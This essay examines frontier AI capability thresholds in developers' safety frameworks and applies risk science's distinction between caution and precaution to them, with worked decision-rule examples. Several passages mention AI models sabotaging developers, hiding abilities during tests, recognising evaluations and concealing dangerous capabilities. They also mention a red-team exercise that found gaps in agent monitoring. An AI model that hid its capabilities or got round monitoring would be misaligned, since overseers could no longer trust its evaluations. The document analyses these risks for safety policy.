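# Caution and precaution in frontier AI deployment thresholds

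## Capability thresholds and the doubts behind them

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer commits to protect a model more strongly or to hold it back. A typical threshold is the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Developers set thresholds in published policies, usually before any model has reached them, and then test new models to see how close they are. The tests are imperfect, and some of the dangers have never occurred, so the people who apply these policies often have to make decisions while in doubt. The right decision depends a good deal on what the doubt is about.

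When Anthropic (2026), the US company behind the Claude models, announced the third version of its safety policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. The company cannot establish how much its models help someone without the relevant training make such a weapon. The models pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long trial with practical laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

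A developer may also want to know whether its own model could sabotage it, for instance by planting flaws in code or hiding abilities during a test. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on this risk for Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month, METR reported that, in a three-week exercise, one of its staff had attacked part of the monitoring and security around Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Such an exercise can show that the monitoring has gaps, but it is much harder to say whether a model would ever try to use them. Researchers have no accepted theory of when training produces a model that works against its developers, or of whether ordinary training does so at all.

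A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or decisions. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as misuse filters, access limits, and protection of the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, so even excellent filters provide little protection if a company's security is poor.

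### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments: if a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example in full.

The if-then commitment starts from the threat that an AI model might stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, which would greatly increase the number of people able to make them. It then defines a capability that someone could in principle check, which the primer calls a tripwire. A model reaches the tripwire if it can interactively advise a malicious person to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that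 advice out of it, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

Part of the appeal is political. People who expect the capability within months and people who doubt it will ever arrive can accept the same commitment, because the sceptics expect it to require little of them beyond the testing.

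The testing is where most of the trouble lies. Ideally, a developer would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise, give half of them the model and the other half only search engines and textbooks, and ask everyone to make and release the weapon. The difference between the groups would be the model's uplift, meaning the increase in a person's ability to cause harm when using the model compared with not using it. Nobody can run that experiment. Carnegie Endowment describes a series of substitutes, each cheaper and further from the real question:

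- laboratory tasks that copy the hardest steps of weapons production with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen;
- trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices by chat, which show where expert help matters most;
- written questions in biology and chemistry, which were the most common kind of test in 2024.

The written questions are deliberately easier than the real task, so if a model does badly on them, the developer can argue that it would be poor at advising on weapons. A good score rules out that argument but doesn't show that the model would advise well. Anthropic's zone of ambiguity is the situation where models pass the easy tests and the hard ones remain slow, expensive and inconclusive.

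Test scores can understate or overstate a model's capabilities. A model that seems to lack a capability may show it when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it better tools, and a model that seems to have the capability may only have memorised similar problems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence synthesis that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a newer problem. Models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. The usual remedy is a buffer, which means that the developer acts when tests suggest a capability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present.

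Frameworks differ in how much they require once a model reaches a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. All twelve include deployment safeguards, and eleven include security for the model weights. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

### Three questions inside one threshold

Anyone who writes a threshold has answered three separate questions, or assumed the answers: whether the route from the model to the harm is real, whether this particular model has the capability, and how much harm would follow if it did.

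The route from capability to harm depends on how the world works, so testing the model alone cannot establish it. For biological weapons, most of the route is familiar: the weapons exist, some people want them, and expertise is one of the things those people lack. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment treats the AI adviser's role as a hypothesis and suggests that the trials with human experts might show whether the basic picture of the risk is sound. If novices failed just as often with a real expert on call, a chatbot would make little difference. For sabotage, far more of the route is uncertain, including whether a model would form a damaging aim at all, whether it would keep that aim hidden, and whether it would act on it outside an experiment.

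Doubt about whether a given model has the capability is measurement uncertainty. The developer knows what it is looking for but lacks a good enough test to find it. Better tests, more time and more skilled testers should all reduce this doubt. But doubt about the route can also make the measurement less reliable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that advanced systems might conceal dangerous capabilities from their testers. If that is a real possibility, a low score on a sabotage test may mean either that the model cannot carry out sabotage or that it hid the ability.

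How much harm would follow depends on matters outside the model, such as how many people would try to misuse it, how far they would get and how well the safeguards hold. A capability is thus only an imperfect stand-in for risk, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Some researchers would rather set thresholds directly in terms of likelihood and impact. Raman and colleagues answer that for rare or novel catastrophes, such estimates rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range when a developer needs a specific cutoff. Most developers have avoided giving numbers. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, every one got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining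 them in measurable terms. Legislators have been more willing to give figures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with international schemes by the think tank CSIS, finds that the current US bills define a catastrophe by more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

Caution is appropriate when a hazard is established and only its likelihood or size is uncertain. This covers doubt about whether a model has reached a defined capability and about how much harm would follow. If the doubt is about whether or how the harm could arise at all, the appropriate response is precaution, because scientists have not established that such a hazard exists.

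By that division, Anthropic's biological case is mostly one for caution, and its sabotage case is mostly one for precaution. Developers do not use the words this way. Anthropic applied the safeguards despite the biological ambiguity and called this "a precautionary approach", and Bengio and colleagues also call similar decisions at other companies "precautionary". The label a company chooses is therefore weak evidence of the kind of doubt it faced. A safer guide is which of the three questions was still open when the company acted.

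### From voluntary policies to legal duties

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had reduced it. Four more companies joined later. Raman and colleagues report that 27 countries and the European Union announced at the same summit that they also intended to define thresholds. That December, seventeen Chinese companies made their own pledges through an industry alliance.

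Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. Most of the frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. Several companies' 2025 revisions added harmful manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), and the ability of a model to copy itself and keep itself running. Several of these newer entries involve routes to harm that researchers still dispute, whereas the early lists relied on weapons and crimes with a long human history.

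Thresholds began to have visible effects in 2025. Several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards. Anthropic did so in May.

The policies keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, including five in the 3.x series that began in February 2026. Their quality also varies. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field,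 but they also found language so vague that an outsider could not easily predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

The twelve companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds as METR defines them. The most recent broad check, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), gathered evidence up to June 2026 on nine leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published none, and the reviewers urged France's Mistral to publish a full one. Coverage is therefore wide among US companies and thin elsewhere, which matters for any threshold whose value depends on competitors observing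 a similar one.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

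New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, as IAPP's *The new frontier* explains. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the act covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a law that also starts in 2027 and, unlike the other two, requires outside evaluation. Congress had enacted no federal equivalent by June 2026, when CSIS ended its survey.

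In the European Union the duty comes from the AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent to developers three weeks later.

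The Californian law largely lets developers choose their own thresholds. The European code is more demanding. It requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one beyond what the model can already do, so they must describe a danger before they have a model that poses it.

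## How risk science separates caution from precaution

Offshore engineers, food regulators and chemical companies had to act on incomplete knowledge long before anyone set thresholds for AI models. Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger in Norway, has studied for more than a decade how caution and precaution differ in such decisions.

In *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, Aven treats the cautionary principle as a basic rule of risk management. People who face uncertainty should be careful, either by not starting an activity or by taking measures that reduce the risk and the uncertainty. How careful they should be depends on other concerns, including cost. The rule covers much of ordinary engineering, such as designs that tolerate abnormal conditions, barriers that limit the damage from an accident, backup components and regular maintenance.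 Aven also lists the precautionary principle among cautious practices, which makes precaution a special case of caution that applies when there is a lack of scientific certainty about an activity's possible consequences.

Aven kept to this arrangement in *The cautionary principle in risk management* (2019), where the cautionary principle is the broader of the two and applies to risk and uncertainty in general. In Aven's usage, anyone who takes precautions is also being cautious, so speaking of two separate principles, one for known hazards and one for unsettled ones, is a simplification. The simplification is still useful because the part of caution outside precaution, where the hazard is established, needs a name. Caution in the narrow sense refers only to that part.

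### Fireproof panels and divers' health

Norwegian regulations require fireproof panels on the walls of offshore living quarters that face drilling and process areas. A fire may be unlikely to reach the living quarters on a particular installation, but fires do occasionally occur in such plants, and the crew needs protection when they do. Aven argues that the exact probability does not matter as long as the authorities judge the risk to be significant. Experience from similar plants justifies the panels without a cost-benefit analysis. This is caution in the narrow sense, because nobody doubts that fire is a hazard or how it would harm the crew.

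Aven's second example looks similar at first. A risk analyst in the 1970s has to estimate the chance that a diver on offshore petroleum projects will develop health problems over the next 30 years because of the work. There are no strong signs that divers will fall ill, so the analyst puts the chance at 1%. Many divers later developed severe health problems.

The analyst's arithmetic may have been correct. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses an assessor's uncertainty given what they know, and 1% may have fairly reflected what people knew at the time. But the figure could not show how poorly people understood the long-term effects of diving.

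When the data are good, an analyst can use them to predict failures. If 200 out of 10,000 units of the same type fail within a year, the analyst can assign a failure probability of 2% and predict about 20 failures among the next 1,000 units. The number of failures is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.4, so there is a 95% chance that it will fall between 11 and 29. The divers' 1% is not backed by a record that supports such a prediction.

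The Society for Risk Analysis glossary (2018), prepared by a committee that Aven led, offers a notation that describes a risk as a triplet (C′, Q, K). C′ is the consequences, Q is a measure of the uncertainty about them, usually a probability, and K is the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. Caution and precaution differ mainly in K. Q may be small for the fireproof panels, as it was for the divers, but K is strong for the panels and was weak for the divers. A manager who saw only Q would have taken the divers' case for a small and well-understood risk.

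Knowledge can also be weak in cases that call for caution rather than precaution. Aven describes an installation where the maintenance staff put the probability of a hydrocarbon leak at 10%, assuming that a special maintenance programme will work. The operations managers are less sure. As production continues, the wells bring up more water and corrosive gas, which can lead to problems that make leaks more likely. Corrosion and leaks are familiar hazards, so this is still a case for caution, but the 10% estimate is only as reliable as the assumption about maintenance.

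### Prevention and precaution in European law

European law makes a related distinction between prevention and precaution. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the precautionary principle and the principle that authorities should take preventive action as separate bases for environmental policy. The treaty does not define precaution, so explanations of how the two differ have come mostly from commentators and officials.

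*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) bases prevention on the likelihood and extent of the damage and on estimates of costs and benefits. Precaution is more demanding because it may require measures while the threat is only conjectural. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* adds Gollier and Treich's distinction between prevention as managing risk and precaution as managing the wait for better scientific information. On that view, a precautionary measure makes little sense unless someone is also trying to obtain that information.

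Prevention is somewhat narrower than caution. The Norwegian authorities did not need an estimate of likelihood before they required fireproof panels, whereas prevention in its strict form relies on one. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case studies on hazards that regulators mostly dealt with too late, avoids this difficulty by using three categories:

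| State of knowledge | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: known impacts, known probabilities | Prevention | Asbestos and lung disease, from 1965 |
| Uncertainty: known impacts, unknown probabilities | Precautionary prevention | Antibiotics in animal feed and resistance in humans, from 1969 |
| Ignorance: unknown impacts | Precaution | CFCs and the ozone layer, before 1974 |

Caution in the narrow sense covers the first two rows. The third row is stricter than most uses of the word "precaution", because nobody can target a measure at an impact nobody has thought of. The agency therefore makes general suggestions for that row, including long-term monitoring, treating a chemical's persistence in the environment as a warning sign, and avoiding dependence on a single technology.

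The table has no obvious place for a harm that scientists have proposed but not demonstrated, which is where precaution is most often needed. For example, in 1974 chemists proposed that CFCs, then common propellants in aerosol cans, could rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the 2013 sequel, notes that Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. This was precaution in the full sense because, when the company acted, there was a plausible mechanism and a serious possible harm, but not yet the evidence that later settled the matter.

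Such decisions have been unusual. Of the 34 case studies in the two volumes, the agency counts only five as describing precautionary action:

- the European ban on hormones in cattle feed;
- European rules on genetically modified organisms, along with some national measures;
- France's 1984 ban on tributyltin, a toxic ingredient of ship paint;
- France's 1999 ban on the pesticide Gaucho;
- "arguably", the European ban on some antibiotics as growth promoters.

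The last item shows how easily the categories blur, since the earlier volume had placed antibiotics in feed one row above precaution.

A hazard can also change category as knowledge improves. The agency places the chance for precautionary action on smoking in the 1950s and 1960s. By the 1990s the harm was known, so action could only be prevention. Asbestos appears twice in the 2001 table because the cancer mesothelioma was still a "surprise" before 1959. Any classification therefore needs a date, and anyone judging a past decision should go by what was known at the time.

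Courts have not always needed to distinguish caution from precaution. In 1998 the European Court of Justice ruled on the European Commission's ban on British beef exports, imposed because of BSE, or mad cow disease. The court held that institutions may take protective measures when there is "uncertainty as to the existence or extent of risks to human health". That wording covers both caution and precaution. The OECD also cites a 2017 remark by the Commission that it is hard to distinguish sharply between precaution and prevention, because science always involves some doubt.

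### What makes an uncertainty scientific

Almost every definition of the precautionary principle makes scientific uncertainty the trigger, but few explain what the term means. Aven (2011) addresses this gap in *On Different Types of Uncertainties in the Context of the Precautionary Principle*, looking for a stronger requirement than an uncertain threat. Otherwise, the principle would apply to practically every risk, including the fire on the platform, since nobody knows whether a given installation will burn next year.

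One candidate for defining scientific uncertainty is the common distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from random variation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty is too broad, because it includes cases where an analyst could resolve the uncertainty by looking up the accident records. Aven also considers expected values, the results of risk assessments, and the problem of establishing an accurate model of cause and effect. In *On the use of the precautionary principle*, Bhandari, Selvik and colleagues (2025) report that Aven chooses the last of these, calling an uncertainty scientific when it is difficult to establish an accurate prediction model for the consequences.

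The criterion fits both offshore examples. Experience with process plants gives engineers a good idea of what a fire would do and roughly how often fires occur. No comparable model linked a diver's working years to illness decades later.

A simpler criterion is only whether science has established that the hazard exists. The Wingspread statement, which scholars and activists drew up in 1998, comes close to this. It calls for precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*).

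The two criteria usually agree because an accurate model of an activity's consequences would show whether the harm can happen. So if people doubt that the hazard exists, they must also lack an accurate model. The criteria disagree when people are certain that a hazard exists but cannot predict what it will do.

Hydrogen is one of these cases. Norway plans to expand its use quickly to cut emissions. Hydrogen has been an energy carrier since the late nineteenth or early twentieth century, and leaks, fires and explosions are recognised dangers. However, Bhandari and colleagues point out that the new production, storage and distribution facilities will differ from earlier industrial ones, and that even well-understood risks may behave differently at large scale. Mass aviation became safe, but it took more than a few years to go from the laboratory to wide use. A rapid expansion leaves little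 time to find problems and learn from them. The researchers expect any predictive model to be extremely uncertain and conclude that precaution is warranted. By the existence criterion, though, large-scale hydrogen use is a case for caution, because hydrogen's flammability is undisputed.

The prediction-model criterion can be applied too broadly. Bhandari and colleagues also apply it to human error, because workers who are used to natural gas may carry over habits that are unsafe with hydrogen. This worry is sensible, but people make unpredictable mistakes in every industry. If human error alone made an uncertainty scientific, the fireproof panels would be a precautionary measure too. The Society for Risk Analysis glossary creates a similar problem by defining a complex system as one for which an accurate prediction model cannot be built from knowledge of its individual parts. A strict reader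 could therefore find scientific uncertainty in every complex system. Aven (2023), in *A risk and safety science perspective on the precautionary principle*, limits the principle to uncertainties and risks that are considerable as well as scientific.

A different weakness of the existence criterion is that its result depends on how one describes the hazard. In the 1970s it was already clear that diving could injure people, but not that it would make them ill many years later. Someone who describes a hazard broadly enough can nearly always say that it exists, and a case for precaution will then look like a case for caution. The remedy is to specify the harm and how it would come about.

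### What the main formulations require

The precautionary principle has no agreed definition. The OECD mentions academic work that found at least 19 definitions. The best-known versions differ in how much doubt can trigger them and in whether they require action or only allow it.

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. It does not specify which measures a state should take. The wording also covers many kinds of doubt, since full certainty may be missing about a hazard's existence, causes or size.

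The Society for Risk Analysis glossary gives two definitions of the precautionary principle. Under the first, if an activity's consequences could be serious and are subject to scientific uncertainties, "precautionary measures should be taken, or the activity should not be carried out". Under the second, regulators may act against potentially hazardous agents "even if conclusive evidence about the potential harmful effects is not (yet) available". Bhandari and colleagues call the first more proactive and the second more passive, since the second permits action without requiring it. The second also has a lower threshold for action, because it does not require the harm to be serious.

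Risk scientists do not always separate caution from precaution. The glossary has no entry for a cautionary principle, even though Aven led the committee. In a companion list of fundamental principles, the Society for Risk Analysis (2018) groups cautionary and precautionary strategies with robustness and resilience, and recommends giving them all more weight as the stakes and uncertainties grow.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives the most detailed version of this distinction. Before authorities invoke the principle, they must identify possible harmful effects and evaluate the science as completely as possible. The principle applies only if the data are too poor to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Whether to act is then a political decision, and it may be right to do nothing or to fund research.

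If the authorities do act, their measures must be proportional to the level of protection they have chosen, and must not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but a milder measure will often do. The authorities should also act consistently with similar cases and examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. They must review the measures as the science develops. The measures are provisional, but they last as long as the data remain inadequate and the risk seems too high, so ending them depends on new knowledge and not simply on the passage of time.

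Bhandari and colleagues object to requiring a prior risk assessment, because the principle is meant for situations where such assessments cannot give accurate answers. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the Commission doesn't expect the assessment to succeed. The assessment is partly meant to rule out arbitrary decisions and dangers for which there are no reasonable grounds. The OECD reports a better criticism, that the Commission never specifies the minimum scientific information required.

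The Commission also draws a distinction close to the one between caution and precaution. Scientists who estimate a safe daily intake of a chemical add a safety factor, which they make larger when the data are less certain. The Commission calls this a prudential approach and warns against confusing it with the precautionary principle. Precaution begins when such adjustments no longer work, because there is nothing to extrapolate from and "cause-effect relationships are suspected but have not been demonstrated". That description combines the prediction-model criterion with the existence criterion. The buffer that AI developers leave below a capability threshold is a prudential safety factor.

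### When the distinction matters

Aven complains that people confuse the precautionary principle with giving weight to uncertainty, which is part of handling risk prudently. As a result, critics who call the principle paralysing or unscientific may be attacking ordinary prudence without realising it. A company can also make a routine safety margin sound like a bold step by calling it precautionary.

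Yet in the earlier paper, Aven goes on to discuss the two principles together and says that the distinction between them is "not essential" for the purpose. The two positions are compatible because Aven is responding there to engineers and economists who think a rational decision should rest on risk analysis and cost-benefit analysis alone. Caution and precaution both give uncertainty more weight than those methods do, so the same defence applies to both.

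The distinction matters when someone has to decide what evidence would justify relaxing a measure. For the fireproof panels, the relevant evidence is how often fires occur and how far they spread. For CFCs in 1977, better figures on aerosol sales would have helped little, because the open question was whether the gases destroyed ozone at all. AI developers face the same question when they decide which studies to fund and when to lift a safeguard.

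### A classification test for AI thresholds

The prediction-model criterion alone cannot separate cautionary AI thresholds from precautionary ones. Nobody has an accurate model of what will follow from the release of a frontier AI system, so nearly every threshold would count as precautionary. The existence criterion separates the two better, provided the hazard is described specifically. The prediction-model criterion can then mark the cases where the classification is open to dispute.

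1. State the harm, the route from the model to the harm, and the date of the decision. "AI causes a catastrophe" is too broad. "A model guides a novice through making a biological weapon" is specific enough.
2. Set aside any doubt about whether the model has the capability. Measurement uncertainty does not make a case precautionary.
3. Ask whether science had settled, by that date, that the harm can arise by that route. If it had not, and a scientific evaluation gave reasonable grounds for concern, the case is one for precaution. If only some steps of the route were in doubt, classify those steps separately and note which doubt the decision turned on.
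4. If science had settled the route, the case is one for caution. Then ask whether an accepted model could predict the consequences at the scale in question. If not, record that Aven's criterion would make the case precautionary.

By this test, the fireproof panels are a case for caution. Viewed from the 1970s, the divers' later illnesses would have been a case for precaution if an evaluation had given grounds for concern. CFCs were a case for precaution in 1977. Large-scale hydrogen is a case for caution, although Aven's criterion would make it a case for precaution.

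## Decision rules for each kind of doubt, with a worked example

A developer that has classified a threshold knows which kind of doubt it faces, but not whether a particular safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The usual rules for caution multiply a probability by a loss, while the rules for precaution are meant for cases where nobody can defend a single probability. All the figures in the worked examples are invented, with losses in arbitrary units.

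### Expected loss and the break-even point

Suppose the route to harm is established and a developer doubts only whether its new model has crossed the capability threshold. Let p be the probability that it has, and L the average harm to expect if it has and the developer adds no safeguard. A safeguard costs C and removes a share r of the harm. The expected loss is then:

- without the safeguard, p × L;
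- with the safeguard, p × (1 − r) × L + C.

The safeguard pays when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to p × r × L > C.

With L = 1,000, r = 0.9 and C = 50, the safeguard lowers total expected loss when p exceeds 50/900, or about 5.6%. At p = 0.3, the expected loss is 300 without the safeguard and 80 with it (30 in remaining harm plus 50 for the safeguard itself).

The break-even point is far below 50%. A developer who waited until the model had more likely than not crossed the threshold would go without the safeguard until its expected benefit was nine times its cost. Doubt about the size of the harm changes little here, because the calculation uses only the average. If L were equally likely to be 200 or 1,800, the break-even point would still be 5.6%.

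Relying on averages is also the method's main weakness. Aven points out that expected values predict well when a total combines many separate events. About 250 people died on Norway's roads in one year, which is a good forecast for the next. For terrorism, the expected number of deaths might be only 0.01 even though an attack could kill millions, so anyone looking only at the average would miss the outcome that matters most. A decision about one frontier model is more like the terrorism case than the road deaths, even when the hazard is familiar.

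### Safety margins and reasonable practicability

The break-even point also shows why a clean test result may not be enough to drop a safeguard. Suppose the developer starts at p = 0.3 and runs a test that detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the capability anyway is

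(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 8.7%.

This is still above 5.6%, so the safeguard is still worth using. A negative result could justify omitting the safeguard only if the test missed fewer than about 12% of capable models.

Developers apply this reasoning in advance when they leave a safety margin, or buffer, below a capability threshold. The margin should be wider when the harm is larger or the safeguard less burdensome, since both lower the break-even probability. A rule-out standard, which requires safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold, follows the same logic.

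Safety regulators in some hazardous industries require operators to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This usually means that an operator must adopt a safety measure even if it costs more than the benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. In the notation above, the operator must act unless C exceeds d × p × r × L, where d is a factor greater than one. With d = 3, the developer would have to apply the safeguard once p passed about 1.9%.

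Aven calls it a common myth that cost-benefit analysis can verify ALARP, even though ALARP resembles such an analysis weighted toward safety. As the divers' 1% showed, you can't always tell from a figure how weak the knowledge behind it is.

### When nobody can defend a single probability

Decision theorists use much the same three categories as the European Environment Agency does: risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Precautionary decision rules mostly address uncertainty, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines to include cases where probabilities are partial, imprecise or missing.

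Imprecise probability represents uncertainty with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In the formal account given in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025), one event counts as at least as likely as another only if every probability assignment in the set agrees. If they disagree, the two events have no ranking.

Suppose researchers disagree about whether a model could lead to serious harm by a certain route. The probability of harm is 0.001 if the sceptics are right and 0.2 if they are wrong. The harm would be L = 10,000. A protective measure costs 200 and halves the expected harm.

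Releasing the model without the measure has an expected loss of 10 if the sceptics are right and 2,000 if they are wrong. With the measure, the figures are 205 and 1,200. The two options have equal expected loss when the probability of harm is 4%. The sceptics' estimate is far below that point and the other estimate is far above it, so the choice that minimises expected loss depends on whom the developer believes.

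### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it is hard to defend as a general policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two options, one worth 7 or 6 and the other worth 15 or 5, depending on circumstances. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible 8 extra points to avoid a possible loss of 1.

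The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, adapted from John Rawls:

- people cannot know the probabilities, or know them only very insecurely;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

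The last condition excludes fanciful disasters, and the philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that other writers have called it an "anti-paranoia requirement". For AI, the second condition is probably the hardest to meet, because a useful model could bring large benefits, and a developer or government that cares about them cannot treat everything above the guaranteed minimum as a minor extra. One defence is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, which might apply to human extinction but is less convincing for smaller harms. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single core principle and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

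Maximin has another awkward consequence in the worked example, because it ignores probability. If the measure halves the size of the harm, the worst outcome improves from 10,000 to 5,200, including the measure's cost. But if it halves the chance of harm and not its size, the worst outcome rises to 10,200, and maximin counts against the measure.

A variant called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) avoids this problem by comparing worst expected losses instead of worst outcomes. The worst expected loss is 2,000 without the measure and 1,200 with it, so the developer should take the measure in either case. Stewart notes that the variant matches ordinary expected utility when the set contains only one probability, and matches maximin when the set excludes no probability.

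Under minimax regret, a developer chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between the loss from that option and the loss from the best choice in hindsight. If the sceptics are right, a developer who took the measure has lost 205 instead of 10, a regret of 195. If the sceptics are wrong, a developer who did not take it has lost 2,000 instead of 1,200, a regret of 800. The developer should therefore take the measure under this rule.

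Maximin and minimax regret can give different answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate may save the lake, may be unnecessary or may fail, and in every case it harms animals that drink the water. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Treatment then results in −5 if it saves the lake, −5 if it is unnecessary and −17 if it fails, while doing nothing results in −12, 0 and −12 in the same three cases. Under maximin, leaving the lake alone is better because its worst result is −12, compared with −17 for treatment. Under minimax regret, treatment is better because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considers the maximin answer the precautionary one. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives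 some weight to benefits forgone.

### The value of waiting

Neither rule accounts for the chance to learn more before deciding. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when one option is irreversible and better information may arrive later, the reversible option has extra value. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the irreversible activity somewhat.

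OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that its owners could clear for farming. They know what the crops would be worth but not the forest, though they can find out by leaving it standing for one period. In the OECD's hypothetical figures, keeping the forest after that period yields a total of 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it is less valuable, while clearing it yields 140 either way. Owners who wait can therefore get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second. Those who promised at the start to preserve the forest forever would get only 60 in the second case, and those who cleared it at once could never get the 320.

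Economists call this benefit of waiting quasi-option value. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a real prospect of learning, and it exists even if nobody is risk-averse. The OECD says that delay gains nothing if the doubt cannot be resolved. Waiting may also have irreversible effects. For example, postponing emissions cuts avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming.

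The size of the benefit varies. The OECD cites research on Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, people required compensation for giving up a year of learning equal to more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvements.

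Expecting better science can weaken the case for restraint now as well as strengthen it. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled a good whose use may cause damage later, while research gradually reveals how serious the damage will be. The prospect of learning more makes it more valuable to keep options open, but it also means that people will be better able to respond later, which makes restraint today less urgent. In the model, scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence, roughly the strength of their motive to save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, judge that the economic case for precaution based on irreversibility is weak once such other effects are considered.

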